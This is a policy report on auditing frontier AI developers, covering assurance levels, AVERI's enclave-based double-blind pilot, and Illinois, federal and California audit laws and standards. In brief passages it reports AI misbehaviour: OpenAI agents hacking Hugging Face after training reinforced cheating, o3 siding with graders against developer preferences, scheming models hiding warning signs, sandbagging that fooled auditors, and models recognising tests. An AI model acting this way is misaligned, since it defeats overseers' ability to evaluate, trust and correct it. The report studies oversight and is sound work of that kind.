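### Why the upper levels are not yet feasible

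Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the best of current practice and count METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they usually tested a model once without examining the company that developed it. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

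AAL-2 needs better procedures more than new technology, mainly more standardised methods and agreed ways to protect trade secrets. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic in 2026 had much of the access AAL-2 requires, but it addressed one question about research speed and did not assess the company's safeguards as a whole.

The two upper levels require auditors to know that nothing important is missing from their evidence. This is very hard because someone can disable a safeguard in moments or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues recommend research on "proof of training", which would let a company show how it used its computing power to produce a model. The more computing power a company can account for, the less it could have used for secret models. Whistleblowers, if rewarded, might report events that are missing from technical records, such as the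 theft of the weights.

Auditors also need confidential evidence, which companies have good reason to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data. A developer could record a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of its system and later prove facts about that system without giving outsiders access to it. These proofs still require too much computing for practical use at scale.

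A connection that lets auditors continuously monitor a data centre might also let attackers in. A data diode, a device that sends information out but accepts no commands, could report that chips are still running an audited model and not training a new one. The paper also calls for independent teams to try to fool all these tools before anyone relies on them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss the technical foundations for this kind of evidence.

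These obstacles already affect policy. Krywko reports that in September, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down the improvement of their models and proposed that embedded evaluators verify the slowdown. Verifying a slowdown means ruling out hidden training, which requires at least AAL-3 on the paper's scale. The paper suggests embedded auditors as one way to monitor companies continuously, but working inside a company does not give them a full account of its chips. Chiodo, the mathematician who has audited AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He argues that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people.

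Companies would also have to let auditors investigate any question the evidence raises. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agreed scope excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed." OpenAI's own analysis, published the same day, found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. An AAL-3 auditor would have had the authority to investigate that training run.

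Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs routinely. It expects that a model may show signs of scheming (secretly working against its developer) partway through training and then learn to hide them. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run, after some extra fine-tuning. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. A model's tendencies can therefore change a lot during training, but the later version behaved worse here, so the result doesn't show that warning signs disappear before release.

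### Conclusions that lapse

An auditor who inspects 40 copies of a model in March learns little about the model in June. Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and the rules for approving releases, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated systems would continuously monitor models' settings and behaviour.

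Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on. An auditor might certify the filter's coverage for as long as the company kept the same model version, filter settings and list of products. If the company launched a voice assistant based on the model, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had checked the new product. Customers and insurers could look up the current status on a public tracker. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

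It is hard to decide which changes should suspend the certificate. If every software update did, and each review took three days, a company that updated its software daily would never have a valid certificate. If only a new model did, the company could weaken the filter and keep its certificate. ABC Company's auditor can set materiality at $1 million, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed on an equivalent threshold for changes to an AI system.

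Auditors could require a review of the filter whenever the company introduces a new product or changes the filter, and whenever tests show that the filter has become less effective, such as when the share of secret test requests that get through rises from 1 to 2 percent. The company would also need to announce planned changes, as the paper recommends, because monitoring software can miss changes that its designers did not anticipate.

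### AVERI and its double-blind pilot

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit, on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported. AVERI is mainly a think tank. It runs pilot audits to show that new methods can work but does not aim to become a regular auditor. It endorsed the Illinois bill that will require annual audits from 2028.

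In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the paper provides "only a vision" and that auditing standards need much more detail. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the standard for evaluators' working conditions, which he calls an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that would settle practical questions, such as when auditors should learn about a company's training process and whether they should work on company laptops.

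The institute raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of its funders, the AI Underwriting Company, has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, and two of the company's staff co-wrote the paper. The company therefore has a business interest in the spread of audits, although Brundage says no single donor provides most of AVERI's money.

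AVERI's best-documented pilot took place in July and August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that outside testing usually exposes either the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights. The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator should be unable to read.

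Google and AVERI first had to approve the code the enclave would run, and the hardware then attested that it was running that code. The weights and the encrypted questions went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Both sides had trade secrets in their code. Software from the non-profit OpenMined was designed to let them hide parts of it while blocking those parts from sending anything over a network. In principle, AVERI could then safely approve code it couldn't read.

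MINT Research reports that some of Google's code was too difficult to adapt in practice, and that AVERI accepted parts that nobody could inspect or restrict in this way. Google's own services also verified and signed the hardware's attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google. The encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, so a repeat might take less work if companies could reuse the contracts.

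The pilot still went well beyond a 2024 trial. That trial used the old public model GPT-2 and public questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so neither side had a real secret to protect. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that was already more than a year old, so it falls outside the paper's own definition of frontier AI. Google received a confidential report, and the public got no safety score. A second test, by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used the institute's own questions.

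The pilot demonstrated a tool that auditors could use, but it was not an audit of Google, because AVERI looked only at a model's answers. The same kind of attestation could help an AAL-4 auditor check that every chip runs the filter. At that level, however, the audited company could not also vouch for the hardware.

### What an assurance level leaves out

A high AAL means that the auditor is confident in its conclusion, not that the company is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The company could still advertise an "AAL-3 audit" and let customers assume that its safeguards are good. Some vendors in New York misled customers in a similar way when they claimed to have passed audits that had no pass mark. Auditors should therefore forbid clients to quote the level without the conclusion.

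Each level combines duration, access, methods and the auditor's independence, which may not rise together. For example, an auditor might have AAL-3 access to the weights but only AAL-1 time to study them. The paper describes its levels as "preliminary sketches". A finished standard could base the level on the weakest element and require the auditor to report the others separately. Otherwise, a company could earn a high grade by giving the auditor only what was easy to give.

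Nobody has measured how often audits at each level reach the wrong conclusion. The sandbagging experiment showed that even auditors with deep access can do no better than chance. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, but auditors can agree and still be wrong. Planting faults would be a better test. With a regulator's permission, a company could secretly remove the filter from a few copies in a controlled setting and check whether the auditors notice.

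The scale also deals mainly with deception by people. At AAL-3, a model might still deceive its auditors through unknown weaknesses in the methods used to align it. In January 2026 the paper estimated that models were at least a few months away from sophisticated scheming to undermine audits. That estimate is now almost a year old, and newer models more often recognise when they are being tested.

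Higher levels may create new problems. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls seating auditors alongside a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An AAL-3 lead auditor would work with the company for years. The separate teams at AAL-4 would reduce this risk but would be hard to staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and qualified people are already scarce.

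The paper's cost estimates may also be too low. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation and related work. That sum covers much more than one audit, but it is many times the paper's estimate of several million dollars a year. The Decoder notes that customers and insurers could press developers to pay. But this pressure would have little effect on developers like Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling its models to businesses.

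A company can satisfy even a well-funded audit without becoming safer, which *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) calls proxy compliance. In that paper's model, an audit's value depends on independence, access, the right to publish, and enforcement. The AAL scale specifies independence and access in some detail, but a high level does not by itself require a company to fix anything.

The long list of authors is weak evidence that experts agree on the scale. The 48 authors come from organisations including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but the paper states that those other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim. Their participation also does not commit their employers. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the evaluators who would have to work at these levels accept how they are defined.

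The lack of criteria is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI audits, and that laws mostly require developers to have safety policies but specify little about what those policies must achieve. The wider field is no more settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI system audits, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66 percent of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

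Without criteria, a developer could promise to put the filter on half its copies, keep that promise and receive an AAL-4 conclusion that it had done so. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it, but they do not recommend a specific solution.

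## Illinois's annual audit requirement and the standards it relies on

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, and the audits start in 2028. The auditor checks whether a developer has met the Act's main duties, especially the duty to follow the safety policy the developer wrote for itself. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet written such standards for frontier AI.

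### Who needs an audit, and from when

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The audit requirement applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up with a very capable model and few customers is exempt.

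The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover emotional dependence on a chatbot, and neither do the definitions in California and New York.

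From January 1, 2027, large developers must register with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of them. Anyone will be able to compare the list with the published audit reports, which isn't possible for New York City's hiring tools.

The duties to have a safety policy and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to find an auditor. The Act doesn't specify what period the audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. An auditor who started on the first day would have no past conduct under the Act to examine, so the first informative reports may not appear until 2029. Developers will at least have policies ready, because California has required them since January 2026.

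### Competence, independence and pay

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with frontier-model safety experts. An accounting firm could therefore qualify if it has used such experts as contractors. Illinois requires no licence, whereas California plans to designate auditors that have shown expertise. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because accountants may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

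A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would count, but it is much less clear whether consulting fees like those Enron paid Arthur Andersen would. The EU's platform rules directly restrict auditors from consulting for the companies they audit, whereas Illinois only requires the audit report to disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them.

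The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment or its amount depend on the result. This bans a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor may keep a client or stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for being too strict.

### What the auditor may see

The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. That is more than auditors of hiring tools in New York can demand. But the clause gives no express right to interview staff, use internal systems or test a model, so an auditor would have to argue that the general duty to audit implies one.

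The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave all copies behind. These terms resemble the on-site review that Casper and colleagues propose for protecting model weights.

The developer may also restrict note-taking, which could conflict with the auditor's duty to follow auditing standards. American financial auditors must keep records detailed enough for an experienced auditor who didn't work on the audit to understand what they did and why they reached their conclusion. An AI auditor who couldn't write down which test logs were missing would struggle to meet that rule. The developer could address this by letting auditors take full notes and store them in a locked room at its offices, where a later reviewer could read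 them.

Legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential, may become another obstacle. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, tells developers preparing for these audits to review the role of privilege. X withheld some evidence from its EU auditor partly on such grounds. The Illinois report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, but it doesn't have to include what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

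### The report and what follows from it

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any "material deviations", recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, describe the methods, and be signed by the lead auditor.

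Illinois left both quoted terms undefined. Suppose a developer promises to have outsiders test every model before release, but skips the test for one model out of ten. That model may have been its most dangerous. One auditor could report substantial compliance with a minor lapse, and another could report a serious breach. The Act also doesn't require auditors to state how confident they are, so a report based on the developer's own statements could contain the same conclusion, in the same words, as one based on months of testing.

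Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and its own high-level summary. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor can check earlier redactions in the developer's safety policy, because the redaction rules are among the duties under audit. The same audit can't check redactions to the audit report itself, because the developer makes them after the auditor has signed it.

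Regulators also receive the redacted version, and the Act gives them no right to the full report on request. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected regulators to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. It would be simpler to send the full report to the state Attorney General and let the developer redact only the public copy.

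The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a developer breaking its own safety policy. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

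A developer may ignore the auditor's recommendations without giving a reason, unlike a platform under the EU's rules. But if the auditor describes a breach, the report could be evidence in a lawsuit. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators".

### Why a vague policy is easier to comply with

The safety policy, called a frontier AI framework, must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its measures against catastrophic risks, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from internal use. The developer must then follow the framework. An auditor can object if the framework has no thresholds, but the Act doesn't limit how high a threshold may be.

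A developer that promises outside experts 20 working days to test each new model breaks its framework if it gives them 18 days with one model, but a developer that promises only that it "may seek outside input where appropriate" can comply without any outside testing. *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the Act but finds similarly vague wording in existing frameworks and concludes that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

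The penalties make this problem worse, because each precise promise gives the Attorney General something to enforce. A developer that expects to miss a target can also lower it. The developer must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, so customers and journalists could notice, but the auditor would then apply the new target.

The audit covers compliance with a ban on misleading statements, which gives the auditor one way to look beyond the framework. Developers must not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the claims were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announces that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with weapons, an auditor could ask for the test results and compare them with the announcement. METR similarly compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's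 risk report. A cautious developer could respond to such checks by publishing fewer claims.

The audit is also narrower than some law firms' summaries suggest. It covers the duties in Section 10 of the Act, which deals with frameworks, public reports and statements. The duty to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor would check whether the framework explains how the developer responds to incidents, but needn't check whether the developer reported each one on time. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have had a wider audit in mind elsewhere in the Act. A developer may comply with an approved federal law instead, provided, among other conditions, that the law requires audits of incident reporting.

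The NYU centre defends the modest scope because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. An auditor can check whether a developer did the 20 days of testing it promised without knowing whether 20 days are enough. Such checks are useful because readers of a framework otherwise can't know whether the company follows it. But a clean report would mean only that the developer kept its promises, and the public might easily take it to mean that the models are safe. The NYU centre itself wants other states to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

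### Financial auditing standards

In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes for audits of private companies' financial statements. Auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) instead. If a court gave the phrase this usual meaning, Illinois would be requiring AI auditors to follow rules written for financial audits.

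Much of the content of financial auditing standards would carry over to AI safety audits. The standards cover how to plan an audit, decide what is material, collect enough evidence, use the work of outside specialists and keep records. At large listed companies, auditors also examine the internal controls over financial reporting, which is close to what Illinois wants for safety.

To test a control, an auditor examines both its design and its operation. Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release. The auditor first checks whether the committee receives the test results in time and has the power to stop a release, then compares the dates of the committee's minutes with the release dates. If the committee approved 2 of 12 models only after customers had them, the control did not operate as designed.

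This procedure can't determine whether the committee was right to approve the other ten. Financial auditors judge a decision about the accounts against accounting principles, but there are no equivalent principles for judging a safety committee's decisions. Financial auditing standards also don't cover how many clean tests are needed to show that a failure is rare, or what to do when a model recognises that it is being tested. ABC's auditor can express materiality in dollars, but a missing safeguard against biological weapons might matter more than anything else in the audit even if it would cost very little to install.

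### Attestation standards and suitable criteria

Accountants have separate standards for checking things other than financial statements, such as greenhouse gas figures or compliance with a contract. Americans call this work attestation, and the AICPA publishes the rules for it. The main international equivalent is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. These attestation standards are the best existing fit for the Illinois audit because they specify how the auditor should work without specifying the subject.

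Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must decide before accepting the job whether the criteria are suitable. The standard has five tests, which a frontier AI framework could fail in different ways:

| Test | What the criteria must do | A framework that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Help readers make their decisions | It counts hours of staff training but doesn't measure danger |
| Completeness | Leave out nothing that could change those decisions | It has a threshold for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks |
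| Reliability | Lead different auditors to similar results | It promises "appropriate" testing |
| Neutrality | Be free from bias | It sets each threshold just above the newest model's score |
| Understandability | Make the conclusion clear to readers | It relies on an internal score that no outsider can interpret |

The AICPA's version has four tests, which are relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness.

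An accountant applying ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. The accountant could therefore readily accept Section 10's legal duty to publish a framework with thresholds as a criterion. The company writes the promises inside the framework, so the accountant has to assess whether they are suitable criteria too. If they are too vague, the accountant must ask for changes, decline the job, or limit the conclusion to the parts with suitable criteria and make that limit clear. A report that listed the promises nobody could audit would put pressure on developers to write better ones. An auditor who isn't an accountant has no obligation to assess the promises this way unless Illinois treats these standards as the generally accepted ones.

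The accountants' standards would also require the auditor to state a level of assurance. An auditor giving reasonable assurance concludes that the developer complied in all material respects, while one giving limited assurance says only that they found nothing to suggest that it didn't. The AICPA doesn't let its members give limited assurance on compliance with a law, so they would have to gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance, or carry out a list of agreed checks and report the results without an overall conclusion. The Illinois report must include a conclusion, so an American accountant might face the same difficulty as the EU's platform auditors, who must be highly confident about duties that are still unclear.

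Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience of SOC 2, a common type of attestation report, could learn to do this work. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a technology company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, using criteria published by the AICPA. The more thorough version covers how the controls worked over several months. Such a report would help an AI auditor judge how well a developer protects its model weights, but it would not cover whether the model can help make a weapon. SOC 2 also shows how much easier an auditor's job is when one body has written both the working rules and the criteria.

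### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

The other established candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, consider the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

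A certifier first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns every year, and the certificate comes up for renewal after three. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in July 2025 and sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. The two standards supply part of what Illinois lacks, namely published requirements for the company, rules for the auditor and a way to supervise the auditor.

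Several frontier developers already have certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. By mid-2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also announced certificates for specified products and services. Amazon's includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Microsoft's includes its 365 Copilot assistant. A certificate for a cloud service may not cover the team that trains the next model, so anyone relying on a certificate needs to check its scope.

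A certificate means the company has a working system for managing AI risks, not that any model is safe. The standard is meant for organisations of every kind, including a small business that uses someone else's chatbot, so it contains no limits on dangerous capabilities. The company decides how much risk to accept. If it accepted a high risk that its model would help someone make biological weapons, recorded the decision and reviewed it every year, it could in principle meet the standard. The public normally sees only the certificate and its scope, while Illinois requires a report.

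An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore can't replace the Illinois audit, but it could save some work. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and an auditor could use the certifier's findings when assessing internal controls. For "best practices", an auditor could also use AEF-1, a standard evaluators wrote for the conditions they work under. AEF-1 covers access and independence, which the accountants' rules were not written to secure inside an AI company, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

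### Internal audit

An outside auditor who visits once a year depends on the developer's own checks between visits. In many large companies, an internal audit department tests whether other departments follow the rules. It reports to the board, so the managers it examines can't easily hide its findings. If a safety team did this job, it would be checking its own work, because it designs the tests and safeguards.

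ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for internal assurance. Illinois asks for governance practices that ensure the developer carries out its framework, but doesn't require a separate department. Latham & Watkins advise developers to prepare for the outside auditor with regular internal reviews, a senior officer in charge of AI safety, board oversight and written procedures for reporting problems upwards. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests a trial audit before 2028.

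Internal auditors could be especially useful for keeping evidence. The Act requires developers to keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but not the test logs, minutes or messages that the auditor would need to read. If a team deletes its logs every 90 days, an external auditor who arrives in December can't examine what happened in March. An internal auditor could save a sample of these records each month. The external auditor would still have to check how the sample was chosen, because internal auditors work for the company and can miss or avoid the same things as their colleagues.

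### The objection that no standards or auditors exist

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, objected mainly to the standards clause when it testified against the bill in May. It argued that frontier AI has no recognised auditing standards, established methods or certified auditors, and that the bill created no process for developing them. Developers could therefore be fined up to $3 million for lacking an audit that nobody could perform. NetChoice proposed removing the audit requirement or first commissioning a study of whether such audits were feasible. In June, NetChoice (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill or strike out the audit clause.

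According to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), Representative Daniel Didech carried the bill in the House. Its sponsors had already delayed the audits until 2028 to give the profession time to develop, and the audit requirement stayed in the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recounts that New York lawmakers, by contrast, removed a similar requirement after months of negotiation in which industry was heavily involved. The centre calls the objection to the audit requirement weak because the delay until 2028 gives everyone time to prepare, the audit only covers the developer's own framework, and a legal requirement will encourage people to develop standards and train auditors.

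NetChoice is right that the Act gives nobody the job of writing the standards. The NYU centre accepts that some help is needed and suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Developers and auditors also have little time, with just under 18 months between the signing of the Act and the first audits. By comparison, the standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 came out about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself, even though it could build on an established system of certification.

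But NetChoice goes too far in calling compliance impossible. Accountants routinely use attestation standards and hired experts to audit compliance with rules outside finance. A developer that engaged such a team in good faith would have a strong defence against a claim that it had failed to have an audit. Some of the testimony also doesn't apply to the final Act. NetChoice objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and to a vague definition of risks to children, but the Act's duties include neither.

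A feasibility study would probably have found too few auditors, since few firms invest in a service that nobody is required to buy. The EU's platform audits produced useful findings without settled standards, but because the criteria were vague, auditors often only checked paperwork. Before 2028, Illinois could reduce this risk by naming ISAE 3000 or the AICPA's attestation standards as an acceptable starting point.

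### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would go further than Illinois and require two kinds of examination. The first is an annual compliance audit, and its wording closely follows the Illinois clause. It would apply to frontier developers that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the developer complied with its own framework and would have an express right of access to staff, systems and records. The bill replaces "generally accepted auditing standards" with "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which avoids the accountants' term but is no more precise.

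A new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. If these requirements were strict enough, a developer could no longer pass an audit by promising very little.

The second examination would apply to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A federally licensed auditor, or independent verification organization (IVO), would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. Conclusions could therefore lapse when the facts changed, much as Brundage and colleagues propose. The developer would have to respond to recommendations within 14 days, and the IVO would then judge whether the response was adequate.

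Under the bill, the IVO would also judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A hypothetical model with $200 billion of expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because 1 percent of $10 trillion is $100 billion. Many people would consider that risk unacceptable, especially those who would suffer the disaster without sharing the benefits. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits and the risk, and test results rarely establish a probability as small as 1 percent for a disaster that has never happened. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to defend, but the risk would be just as hard to measure.

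Enforcement under the bill would be tougher than in Illinois. Each day of a violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a 30-day breach could bring $30 million in penalties. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could suspend the model's use. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

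The bill would also override state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists the Illinois Act among the laws this clause targets. Illinois would voluntarily accept some federal substitutes, but only if they required equivalent audits. If Congress overrode the state audit and then weakened the federal one during negotiations, developers could face less scrutiny than Illinois now requires.

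OpenAI announced support for parts of the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that the company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Representatives of both parties had introduced the bill on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action by early September except referral to two House committees. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

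## California's auditor rules and the question of who checks the auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a public register of people and firms that sell certain AI audits. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. Illinois does require this of frontier developers, but without specifying who will write the auditors' standards. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

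### How SB 813 selects expert auditors

SB 813 calls the designated auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs), the same term the federal FRONTIER Act uses for its licensed auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for designation by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise on staff, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the company it assesses. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply.

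Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Suppose one firm plans to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons by having biologists attack its safeguards for 20 days, while another plans to give the model a public quiz of 200 questions. The agency has to decide whether either plan shows enough expertise, and SB 813 sets no minimum. This flexibility lets an IVO replace a quiz without waiting for the Legislature once models have learned to recognise it. It also takes the choice of test away from the developer. But if the agency designates both firms, a developer that wants an easy audit can hire the one that uses the quiz.

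An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, on grounds that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because anyone who steals an auditor's files could learn about a developer's safeguards.

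Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its standards, its methods and any change in funding that bears on its independence. The report doesn't have to include the results of any audit.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. Customers or insurers might still ask a developer for an IVO's report. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive. If a hospital sued a developer whose AI agent had shut down the hospital's network, the developer could cite an audit of its monitoring as evidence that it had taken care, and the hospital could reply that the audit had left out agents. The clause mentions only the fact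 of the audit, so judges will have to decide how much an audit's scope and findings should count.

### A register with no entrance exam

AB 1405 covers more auditors than SB 813 but requires less of them at the start. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Because California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, an audit of whether a developer had done so would count. A stand-alone test of whether a model can write malware probably would not count, so evaluators such as METR could continue much of their current work without registering.

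The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires no examination or proof of competence before registration. The auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure, which must explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes this information but doesn't have to check that the methods work. Its website must say that registration is not an endorsement. However, auditors must print their registration numbers on their advertisements, and some readers will take the number as an endorsement.

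The rules for registered auditors are stricter than the entry requirements:

- They can't audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
- They can't audit a system or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated.
- They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
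- People working on the audit can't seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.
- The team must collectively have the skills the audit requires.
- The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

The second rule addresses a conflict of interest that divided New York's auditors of hiring algorithms, some of whom also advised clients on reducing bias. In California, a consultant who had built a client's bias controls couldn't audit them, but one who had given only general advice might argue that the rule didn't apply because they hadn't designed anything.

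California's ten-year rule could conflict with Illinois law, which lets a developer forbid its auditor to take copies away. The two states impose similar duties, so many developers will want one audit to satisfy both. But an auditor who leaves all the evidence in a locked room at the developer's offices might not be keeping it as California requires.

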